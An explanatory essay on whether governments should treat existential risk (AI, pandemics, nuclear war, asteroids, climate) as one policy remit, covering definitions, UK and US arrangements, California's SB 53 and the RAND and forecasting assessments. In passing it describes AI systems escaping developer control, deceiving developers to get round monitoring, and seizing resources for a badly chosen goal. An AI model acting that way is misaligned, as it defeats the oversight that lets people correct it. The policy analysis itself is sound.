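# Existential risk as a single policy remit for AI safety, bioengineering and catastrophe prevention

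## What a remit for existential risk means and where the idea came from

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, in the wider sense most scholars use, of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Governments already employ people to work on most of the likely causes: nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and, more recently, advanced AI. These people mostly work in different departments. Some scholars and legislators would rather treat these risks as one policy field, under one public body with a single remit. A remit defines the matters a body is responsible for and its duties and powers over them.

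The US Congress came close to officially defining what a body responsible for existential risk would cover in 2022, when it wrote a list of examples into what is now the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The list includes nuclear war, the worst pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, asteroid or comet impacts, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. AI, which the list does not name, falls under emerging technologies, as does much of bioengineering.

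A list of hazards isn't enough to define the remit, because the same hazard can vary widely in severity. According to Parson's *The Big One* (2007), ten-metre asteroids strike more than once a year and explode in the upper atmosphere with about the force of an early atomic bomb. Ten-kilometre asteroids strike every 50 to 100 million years and would kill most or all people on Earth. Only the large ones belong in the remit, so it also needs a test of severity, and definitions of existential risk differ on what that test should be.

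### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard meaning. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, would be horrible, but Bostrom classed both as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) added that the extinction must be premature and that the potential must be for desirable development.

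Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, shortened this in *The Precipice* (2020) to a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes this wording and Ord's explanation that "humanity" is not meant to exclude other animals, the environment or whatever might succeed *Homo sapiens*. Ord put it more bluntly in Oxford Alumni's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, saying that either everybody dies or civilisation collapses and cannot recover.

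Congress defined existential risk more narrowly in section 821 of Title 6 of the US Code, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". That definition excludes a war that leaves a few hundred thousand people alive with no prospect of ever rebuilding. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a policy report from Oxford researchers, counts such an outcome as an existential catastrophe.

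The statutory wording is also odd because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, therefore argues that only early extinction can count as the catastrophe. This is unlikely to mislead officials. The practical problem is how to classify catastrophes that leave survivors, which Congress addressed with a companion term. "Global catastrophic risk", defined in the same section, covers events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) kept both meanings in their assessment for the research organisation RAND, published after the act. An office responsible for both terms would cover a ruined world with a few survivors, while one responsible only for "existential risk" in the statutory sense would not.

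The statute's third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", sets the lowest bar. It covers anything that might cause systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, even without significant harm to civilisation. The statute lists its examples under this term, so a hazard can be on the list without meeting the test for either of the other two.

Scholars disagree about how many deaths make a catastrophe global. In *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) cite three thresholds: the loss of a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people today), the loss of a quarter (about two billion), and one million deaths. Covid-19 killed well over a million people but far fewer than 800 million, so it counts as a global catastrophe only under the lowest threshold.

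### The other terms

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In discussions of catastrophe, it usually concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Biology uses three terms for what AI covers with one. Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to dangerous biological material, or its accidental release. Biosecurity means preventing its theft, misuse or deliberate release, and also covers dangerous knowledge. Bioethics is the study and review of what is morally acceptable to do to people, embryos, animals and ecosystems in medicine and biology. A cracked flask is a biosafety problem, a stolen flask is a biosecurity problem, and whether to edit an embryo at all is a bioethics question. One laboratory can raise all three, especially if it does dual-use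 research, which can be used for good or harm.

In practice, biosafety is easily separated from other concerns about biotechnology. In 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They agreed to match the level of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to put off some experiments, including those using DNA from pathogens. Their biosafety recommendations became the basis for much American regulation. But Sundaram (2023) points out in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that the organisers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda, and that only one bioethicist attended.

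Resilience, in its narrow sense, is the capacity to keep people alive and restore essential functions once a catastrophe has begun. Officials often use the word more broadly. In its resilience action plan, the UK Government uses it for everything from anticipating and preventing an emergency to recovering from one, which makes it nearly a synonym for risk management.

Disaster researchers also divide risk into hazard, the thing that can do harm; vulnerability, the weakness that lets it do harm; and exposure, whatever brings the two together. Beard and Hobson (2024) use earthquakes as an example in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. Earthquakes seldom kill anyone on their own. People die because they live in places where the ground shakes, in buildings that collapse. The lists above cover only hazards, but a government could just as well define its remit by vulnerabilities.

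### How separate worries became one category

The category of existential risk grew out of fear of the atomic bomb. In June 1945 scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, helped advance the Franck report, which foresaw a nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise attack on Japan. The same circle of scientists, based in Chicago, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later that year and put its Doomsday Clock on the cover in 1947. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto in 1955, and from 1957 the Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Fears already extended beyond nuclear weapons. Russell told Einstein that the H-bomb "does not exhaust the destructive possibilities of science", and that the dangers of germ warfare might soon be just as great.

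The first physical link between some of the hazards was dust. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs by throwing dust into the stratosphere and blocking out the sun. Within a few years Carl Sagan and others argued that soot from burning cities could do the same after a nuclear war, and studies of volcanoes pointed to a similar effect from large eruptions. The early models of this "nuclear winter" were crude, and researchers still argue about how much a limited nuclear war would cool the planet. Still, asteroid impacts, nuclear war and large eruptions, which have unrelated causes, could all lead to failed harvests. The *Bulletin* widened its scope more slowly. It formally made climate change a factor in setting the Clock in 2007 and later added disruptive technologies as a third.

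SJ Beard and Emile Torres, in a history of the field that opens Beard and Hobson's anthology, date existential risk as a unified subject to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Earlier writers had mostly considered one scenario at a time, but Bostrom considered existential risks as a class. The first people to organise around the subject were transhumanists, who hoped that technology would transform the human condition and feared that uncontrolled AI might end humanity first. Beard and Hobson think this origin still shows in the field's arguably disproportionate focus on technologies, such as AI and biotechnology, that many of its researchers also want to see developed. A government that adopts the category should probably know this history, but it need not adopt the philosophy behind it, since people can want protection from a pandemic without holding any view about humanity's cosmic potential.

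Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and prolific writer on law and economics, dealt with four risks in *Catastrophe* (2004): asteroid impacts, global warming, bioterrorism, and a hypothetical particle-accelerator accident that would convert the Earth into a small ball of exotic matter. Posner argued that all four deserved more attention and spending, and that officials could examine them all with a single framework based on cost-benefit analysis. Parson was persuaded that each risk should be taken more seriously, but not by the single framework, which is the part of the argument that bears on a common remit. Parson thought the case for each risk rested on arguments particular to that risk, and that Posner developed the framework thinly and applied it unevenly.

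Posner's selection has also dated. The book set aside natural pandemics as too small to count and superintelligent machines as decades away. By 2017 the Global Priorities Project listed AI among the leading existential risks, alongside nuclear war, extreme climate change and engineered pandemics. It added global totalitarianism and gave particle accelerators no heading of their own. Any list of risks written into a remit will probably look partly outdated within fifteen years.

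*The Precipice* came out in 2020 and, together with Covid-19, moved the idea towards policy. Ord wrote a piece for that year's UN Human Development Report and remarked, in a note from the Future of Humanity Institute, that the UN already did a lot on individual risks but less on existential risk as a whole. Ord (2022) followed this in the same series with *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* In Washington, senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced a bill for an interagency taskforce. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed it in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, arguing that pandemics and other such risks had caught the government "flat-footed". In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, the source of the definitions above and of a duty in the U.S. Code to report on these risks every ten years.

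### Who handles each hazard today

The United Kingdom is a convenient example because it publishes how it divides responsibility for emergencies. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, designates a lead government department for each type of emergency, usually the one that already makes policy in the area and has the expertise. The table draws mainly on the August 2023 list, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*. The AI row comes from Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis's answer to a parliamentary question (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

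| Hazard | Who leads in the UK |
|---|---|
| AI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which keeps an AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios |
| Natural pandemics | Department of Health and Social Care in England; the devolved governments elsewhere |
| Engineered pathogens | Accidental release: Department of Health and Social Care in England, with the Health and Safety Executive as workplace regulator. Deliberate release: generally the Home Office, with the environment department (DEFRA) for recovery in England |
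| Nuclear war | No entry as such. Foreign Office for threats to UK territory; Home Office for malicious nuclear release; energy department for radiation arriving from abroad |
| Climate change | No entry as such. DEFRA for floods and drought in England |
| Asteroids | No entry among the natural hazards |
| Supervolcanoes | Only eruptions that disrupt air traffic: Met Office and Department for Transport |

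Someone may still be working on a hazard whose entry is blank. The government left a small number of risk types off the list on grounds of national security, and nuclear war may well be among them. The volcano row is harder to excuse, because it covers the disruption to airlines but leaves out the damage a catastrophic eruption would do to harvests.

An engineered pathogen is harder to assign to a department than the other risks, because who leads depends on how it got out, which may be unknown in the first weeks. In such cases, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which department should lead, and coordinates the response until one does. The Cabinet Office has also been expanding its role. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK Government reported that the Cabinet Office had written internal operational plans for each catastrophic risk, with thresholds for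 taking over the response itself. The British system is therefore already less scattered than the table suggests.

### The usual reasons for and against grouping

People who favour a single remit usually argue first that existential risks are neglected. Protection from a global disaster, whether an asteroid or a pandemic, benefits even countries that pay nothing towards it, so each country has a reason to underinvest. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Ord says humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream. They also argue that different hazards call for some of the same responses. Food for a world without sunlight is useful whether an asteroid or a war darkened the sky. Planners call this an all-hazards approach, and the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a companion to the public list of the country's most serious risks, already describes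 preparing for the consequences that many risks share.

Risks can also interact, with one disaster setting off another or making it worse. In an example from the Global Priorities Project, governments are cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere when a war or pandemic stops the spraying for more than a few months. The suppressed warming would then arrive very fast. A climate office and a pandemic office working separately could each miss this risk.

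The case for leaving each hazard with the agencies that already handle it starts with expertise. Tracking asteroids, inspecting laboratories and testing AI models require different skills, and the people who have those skills already work in these agencies. The hazards also differ in their causes and remedies. One powerful country could deflect an asteroid alone, while preventing nuclear war takes cooperation from most or all of the world's nations. Unlike a volcano, a terrorist with a pathogen will change plans in response to a defence.

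The remaining objection is that the mission would be unwieldy. When Congress ordered a report assessing global catastrophic risk, it told the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate with sixteen groups of officials, from the president's national security adviser to the heads of NASA and the US Geological Survey. A body with powers over the same risks, rather than just a duty to report on them, would have to be ready for a nuclear exchange that could happen within minutes while also working on climate change, which unfolds over decades.

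## Deciding which risks belong inside the remit

How unwieldy a single body would be depends largely on how its founding law defines its remit. The law could name the hazards, as Congress did. It could set a level of harm and include any risk that might reach it. It could start from weaknesses that make many hazards more dangerous, such as a food supply that needs sunlight. Or it could assign the body any risk that no other body is responsible for. These rules lead to mostly the same result for large asteroids but to different results for much else, including gene drives, climate change and the effects of AI taking a large share of people's jobs.

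### Naming the hazards

A list is the easiest rule to apply. If supervolcanoes are on it, nobody has to prove that they are dangerous enough. But drafters can only list what they have thought of. The catch-all for emerging technologies in the U.S. Code should keep its list from going out of date, but it also removes much of the list's certainty, because almost any new technology threatens something. An official who wanted to include driverless lorries would only have to show that they met the definition's severity test, which has no numerical threshold.

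Wording can also be too narrow. The same list covers only "sudden and severe changes to the climate", which would exclude warming that took a century to ruin harvests, even though such warming could do just as much harm.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), it names four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The list does not include mass unemployment, and a developer can tell fairly easily what each of the four risks covers.

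### Setting a level of harm

A severity threshold handles surprises better because it includes any hazard that could do enough damage, even one nobody has heard of. California set a numerical threshold in SB 53, its September 2025 law on frontier AI developers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

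The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

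The lowest scholarly threshold for a global catastrophe, a million deaths, is 20,000 times higher than a threshold of fifty people, and a tenth of humanity is 16 million times higher. A threshold of a billion dollars in damage is also low, since a single bad hurricane can do far more.

The low figure suits California because SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report what goes wrong. It makes sense for the state to hear about failures while they are small. Even below that figure, a developer must report a loss of control that injures one person. It must also report a model that deceives it to get round its monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. But a body for existential risk that borrowed California's definition could spend most of its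 time on accidents that an ordinary emergency office can handle.

Congress defined "global catastrophic risk" without using numbers. The same section also defines a lower category, the "catastrophic incident", which need only severely disrupt life "in an area". An official with a credible forecast of 20 million deaths worldwide could not tell from the wording which category applied. Chin uses a more definite standard for research, either several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order, but the second criterion is also vague.

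A threshold also needs some test of likelihood, or anything imaginable gets in. SB 53 has one in the words "foreseeable and material".

A harder problem is that severity depends on more than the hazard itself. Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole, in a chapter of the anthology edited by Beard and Hobson, plotted active volcanoes alongside bottlenecks in world manufacturing and transport. They argue that even a fairly small eruption could do worldwide harm if it happened near one of these bottlenecks. A law that set its threshold by eruption size would leave out such an eruption.

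### Starting from shared weaknesses

Shahar Avin, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues break each catastrophe into three parts in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), which Beard and Hobson reprint. Something pushes a critical system past its safe limits, the damage spreads around the world, and people fail to prevent or contain it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond a certain point could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. In a large asteroid strike, the critical system is the food supply, dust in the atmosphere spreads the damage, and the failure is not having the technology to deflect the asteroid.

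The critical systems range from the physical conditions for life, through cells, bodies and ecosystems, to things people have built, such as health care and utilities. Wind and water can spread the damage, and so can anything that copies itself, including a virus, a computer worm or an idea. Instructions for making a pathogen at home are dangerous partly because people can share them. Prevention can fail because of individuals, institutions or relations between states. Avin and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident, where Japan's nuclear regulators were also supposed to promote the industry.

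They charted eight scenarios by critical system and means of spread, but left out the failures behind them because including these would have split each scenario into many. A pandemic that began because nobody paid for veterinary surveillance needs a different remedy from one that began with a laboratory leak.

Avin and colleagues meant their scheme to organise research, but it could be turned into a legal test under which the body would cover any threat that could break a critical system, spread worldwide and get past existing defences. A flood that ruined one country's crops would fail this test unless the shortage spread. Passing the test wouldn't settle how much money a threat should get. Avin and colleagues caution that a measure against several risks isn't automatically a higher priority, because likelihood, effectiveness and cost also matter.

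Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas take the idea further in "Governing Boring Apocalypses", a chapter in Beard and Hobson. They think researchers pay too much attention to spectacular hazards and too little to the slower, duller ways in which a civilisation can fail. They write existential risk as a product of the three factors that disaster researchers use:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

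In his introduction to risk studies for the Effective Altruism Forum, Nathaniel Cooke warns readers not to plug numbers into such formulas. The multiplication is still a useful illustration. If any one factor is close to zero, so is the risk, so a government that cannot stop a hazard can still protect people by reducing another factor. A minor hazard can also do enormous harm if a society is fragile enough.

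Liu, Lauta and Maas sort vulnerabilities and exposures into four types. Some come with existing, such as needing food and air, or possibly living in a computer simulation that someone could switch off. Others persist because nobody has acted, like the lack of an asteroid defence. People create the third type by accident, as when farmers everywhere grow the same few staple crops and one engineered crop disease could threaten much of the world's food. The fourth type is deliberate, as when governments keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning, accepting a higher risk of accidental war for the sake of deterrence.

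This approach has no obvious limit when used to set a remit. The vulnerabilities that Liu, Lauta and Maas list include distrust of government, globalised diets and social norms that favour large families. All of these might matter in a catastrophe, but a body with powers over all of them would be something like a second government. Liu, Lauta and Maas concede that the added complexity makes responses harder to frame, and they leave open whether the approach is worth that difficulty. Avin and colleagues' three-part test is easier to limit, though someone would still have to judge which systems are critical.

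### Taking what nobody else owns

The least disruptive rule gives the new body only the risks that no other body handles, so existing departments would keep their staff and powers. In Britain, the new body would handle asteroids and the failed harvests after a huge volcanic eruption, because neither has a lead department on the government's 2023 list.

Whether a department already owns a risk has little to do with how dangerous the risk is. A remit limited to unowned risks would exclude pandemics and AI, which have departments, and would include trivial problems unless the law added a severity test. Ownership is also hard to determine from an official chart. Britain's list of emergencies has no separate entry for climate change, yet the government has a climate policy. A department can be formally responsible for a risk and have only two people working on it. The new body would also lose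 part of its remit whenever another department took on one of its risks, which would make it hard to build up expertise.

### Eight cases

The table applies one version of each rule: Congress's list, a threshold of a tenth of the world's population, Avin and colleagues' three parts used as a test, and Britain's division of responsibilities. Most of the entries are judgements that a lawyer could dispute. Three of the cases need explaining. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population such as mosquitoes.

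| Case | Named hazards | Level of harm | Shared weakness | Nobody else's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | In, by name | In | In: dust would ruin harvests worldwide | In: no lead department listed |
| Pandemic pathogen | In if severe | Only the very worst; Covid-19 is out | In | Out: health departments lead |
| Mirror bacteria | In, as an emerging technology | In, if the warnings are right | In | Out on paper: engineered pathogens have lead departments |
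| Heritable genome editing | Arguable, as an emerging technology | Out | Out: it spreads only from parent to child | Out: fertility regulators cover it |
| Gene drive | Arguable, as an emerging technology | Out, unless it wrecked a major food source | In if it could damage ecosystems across the world | Out at home; unclear once it crosses a border |
| AI acting against its developers' intent | In, as an emerging technology | Only if it could kill on a vast scale | In if it could disable power, food or health systems | Out: the science department leads on AI |
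| AI-driven unemployment | Arguable, as an emerging technology | Out: few direct deaths | In if it could break economies worldwide | Out as unemployment; in as a cause of wider breakdown |
| Climate change | Only if sudden and severe | Only the extreme outcomes | In | In on the emergency list; out in practice |

The list's worst mistake is judging climate change by its speed instead of its damage. Its catch-all phrase is also broad enough to include gene drives that threaten only one species of mosquito.

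The severity threshold is the most sensible test for catastrophes but a poor one for warnings. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and did little harm, the incident would fall outside the remit, even though a body charged with preventing something worse would need to know about it. The remit should probably have two thresholds, a low one for what others must report to the body and a high one for what the body is responsible for.

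Only the shared-weakness rule clearly includes slow climate change on its merits. Its drawback is that it can also include unemployment. The leftover rule excludes pandemic pathogens and misbehaving AI, which supporters of a single body usually care about most.

Heritable genome editing doesn't clearly belong under any of the rules. It raises serious questions about consent and inequality, but there is no obvious way it could kill a tenth of humanity. Anyone who wants one body to cover both bioethics and engineered pathogens therefore needs a reason other than catastrophic risk, such as the expertise the two subjects share.

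### Risks that build up slowly

Most of these rules fit unemployment and climate change poorly because the catastrophe may never happen at a single moment. *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (Kuhlemann, 2018) calls such risks "unsexy". As Cooke summarises the argument, "sexy" risks fall clearly within an academic discipline, strike suddenly and involve technology as either cause or cure. Asteroid strikes and hostile AI takeovers are examples. Unsexy risks cut across disciplines, build up gradually and come mostly from how people behave. People get used to each small worsening, so their idea of normal shifts.

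The leftover rule could miss unsexy risks, although they cross so many fields that no existing institution fits them. In the talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), Kuhlemann also complains that people tend to recharacterise these risks as something else, and a relabelled risk will look as though it already has an owner. Researchers have a similar blind spot. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* describes two literatures that seldom engage with each other, one on slow and possibly irreversible changes to the planet and the other on sudden cataclysms.

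Kuhlemann's main example of an unsexy risk is overpopulation. It shows how broad a remit might become, because a body responsible for overpopulation would need a policy on how many children people have.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a similar distinction for AI. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

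Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. Political and corporate resistance has kept basic income schemes too small to help much. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has worn away trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, disinformation hinders efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

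In this story, unemployment threatens civilisation only indirectly, by leaving society less able to cope with the blackout. Liu, Lauta and Maas suggest another indirect route, in which job losses and other disruptions from AI make the public so anxious and distrustful that governments regulate badly and find it harder to cooperate on other existential risks.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. The reply is that the modern world is far more interconnected, as shown by how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. Covid is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

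Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that officials could monitor for critical thresholds, but leaves setting those thresholds to later work. This is a serious gap for anyone drafting a remit, because legislators cannot require a body to act at a threshold that nobody has defined.

A narrow remit would cover the end of Kasirzadeh's scenario, because an AI-driven attack on the power grids of three continents would meet almost any test for inclusion, but it would miss the years of decline beforehand. Kasirzadeh proposes central control only for the most advanced AI, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, alongside a network of separate bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. Someone can therefore take accumulative risk seriously and still want the labour ministry to deal with unemployment.

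Another objection to including slow-building risks is that the remit could then cover almost anything and would give the body no clear direction. Public debt, loneliness and bad schools all weaken a society somewhat. If they all count, staff cannot tell from the law what to work on, ministers cannot tell whether the body has failed, and every other department has a reason to fight it. Experience with regulating technology gives this objection some support. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that risk management has tended to go better where the causes of harm are well understood, and worse where the technology is diffuse and weakly defined or where the risk depends heavily on how people and politicians respond. AI-driven unemployment is difficult on both counts, so it would be harder to regulate, though it may be no less dangerous.

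This reply is a stronger argument against giving the body powers over slow-building risks than against asking it to monitor them. The U.S. Code requires a report every ten years that includes a comprehensive list of possible threats, even very unlikely ones, and expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years. Officials can include a threat in that report without taking responsibility for it away from anyone. A founding law could similarly give the body powers over threats that pass a high severity threshold, and only a duty to report on the rest. The labour ministry would stay responsible for unemployment, and the body would warn ministers if unemployment was making a blackout or a pandemic harder to survive.

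The law would also need a way to change which risks it covers. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the statute's definitions of the models and developers it covers. That review doesn't include the definition of "catastrophic risk", but a law on existential risk should require regular review of that definition too.

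## Comparing unlike risks and dividing money between them

A body responsible for several risks has to divide its budget between them, which means comparing, say, an asteroid strike with an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. Congress wanted numbers for such comparisons when it ordered regular assessments in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The researchers who carried out the first assessment supplied some numbers but declined to build it around them, for reasons that bear on any attempt to set one budget for all the risks.

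### What Congress asked for

According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the original bill would have given the assessment to an interagency committee. The final act gave it to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Their first report was due in December 2023.

The 30-year estimates that the U.S. Code requires must give likelihood and consequences separately. This is sensible because risks with the same expected harm can require very different preparations. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing all eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of 8,000 people.

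Besides the combined estimate, officials must give one for each of the most worrying threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible", so they can leave out a number they don't trust. The combined estimate has no such exception, although it is hard to see how they could add up the risks without first estimating each one. Officials must also forecast whether the total risk will rise or fall significantly over the following ten years, and explain what stops them from assessing it better.

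The ten-year gap between reports is reasonable for asteroids and volcanoes, which change very little, but far too long for AI. If the schedule holds, an assessment from 2024 will be the official one until the end of 2033.

### What RAND found

The Department of Homeland Security gave the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis and colleagues, RAND, 2024) covers the hazards on Congress's list, treating AI as the emerging technology and synthetic biology as a possible cause of pandemics.

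Willis and colleagues reviewed existing unclassified research instead of building new models. They asked the same questions about every hazard: what causes it, what it could do, how good the evidence is, whether it is getting worse and what people could do about it. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, social breakdown and the loss of basic human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They argued that counting deaths alone was not enough because an event that killed relatively few people could still bring down governments and stop society from working.

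| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they occur; weaker on when, where and with what global effects |
| Asteroid or comet | About 30 m across: every 100 years. About 300 m: every 100,000 years. About 3 km: every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less so |
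| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; over 4°C less than 1% | Good for near-term temperatures; much weaker on tipping points |
| Pandemic | No single figure | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Only volcanoes and asteroids have anything like a measured frequency. Over 30 years, the period Congress chose, RAND's figures imply about a 0.2% chance of a supereruption and a 0.0003% chance of a three-kilometre asteroid impact. The eruption is nearly 700 times as likely, but that doesn't mean it should get 700 times the money, because a budget also has to account for how preventable each disaster is and how bad it would be. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a supereruption, whereas NASA has already tested one way of deflecting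 an asteroid. The asteroid might also be worse.

The estimates for nuclear war vary too widely to be much use for budgeting. Depending on which one an official believed, they might spend nothing on preventing a nuclear war or nearly the whole budget.

Willis and colleagues concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. They expected the risk from volcanoes to stay the same, the risk from asteroids to stay the same or fall because of better detection, and the risks from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics to rise. They are inconsistent about AI, marking the risk as increasing in a table of trends but writing in the text that the uncertainty is too large to determine the change with any confidence.

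They also sorted the hazards by the quality of the evidence and by how far the damage would spread. They thought FEMA and other agencies could use their existing planning systems to start organising a response to hazards with good evidence and regional damage, such as small asteroids or stronger hurricanes. For the rest, governments would need new methods and in some cases new institutions. They recommended detailed plans for hazards with adequate evidence and research funding for the others.

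This is good advice for planners but risky as a rule for spending. Scientists understand asteroids well because orbits are predictable, but they understand engineered pandemics badly because those depend on what a few people decide to do. This difference in understanding doesn't show which hazard is more dangerous, so a government that allocated money by the strength of the evidence could prepare very well for the hazards that are easiest to study and underfund more dangerous ones.

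### Why RAND didn't rely on probabilities

Willis and colleagues chose not to put probabilities at the centre of the assessment, partly because they considered the evidence too thin. AI has no history of catastrophes, supereruptions are too rare and too long ago to provide much data, and extreme climate change is poorly understood. The usual remedy is to question experts in a structured way and combine their answers. Willis and colleagues doubted that this would work for very new or poorly understood risks, and said they would have low confidence in probabilities for such risks from any source.

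Their other reason applies even where the numbers are good. Analysts multiply probability by consequence mainly to rank risks on one scale. The six hazards come from such different processes that a ranking, in their view, would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Equal probabilities for a supereruption and a nuclear war would hide the fact that the risk of war, which depends on decisions rather than geology, can change overnight.

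They described how each catastrophe might unfold, step by step, instead of ranking the risks. Such an account shows which steps scientists understand and where someone could intervene. A government can also use it to test a proposed defence against a particular chain of events.

Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett describe the same difficulties in a paper summarised in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Risk & Decision Analysis*. They list the lack of precedent, the way the risks interact, and severity that is extremely large and "possibly infinite". If severity were infinite, every extinction risk would tie for first place in a ranking by expected harm, because even a tiny chance of infinite harm gives an infinite expected harm. One way round this is to compare only the probabilities of the same outcome, such as human extinction, and leave its value out of the calculation.

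Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, were more hopeful about combining the hazards. Integrated assessment brings together several lines of research to help with a practical problem, often in public policy. RAND's assessment does some of this, since it covers how the hazards interact. For instance, AI could help someone start a pandemic, and a pandemic could raise the risk of war. But Willis and colleagues didn't include a combined estimate of the risk in their list of tasks, although the act asks for one. Their approach gives ministers a much better understanding of each hazard, but not a way to decide whether to move $100 million from one to another.

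### Asking forecasters instead

Structured questioning of experts, the method RAND doubted, has at least had a serious trial. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). It recruited 80 experts, many of them specialists in one of the risks, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants first made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams, some of which mixed the two groups.

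Nobody can pay forecasters in 2100 for being right about extinction. The organisers instead rewarded them for accuracy on short-term questions, for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts:

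| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The groups' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of about eight for AI and 100 for engineered pathogens. Months of debate, with money offered for changing people's minds, did little to bring their estimates closer.

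The severity threshold also affects the ranking. Experts and superforecasters both thought AI was the most likely of the three to cause extinction. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the experts still put AI first, but the superforecasters put nuclear war first. A body's priorities could therefore depend on the threshold in its founding law, even if everyone agreed on the forecasts.

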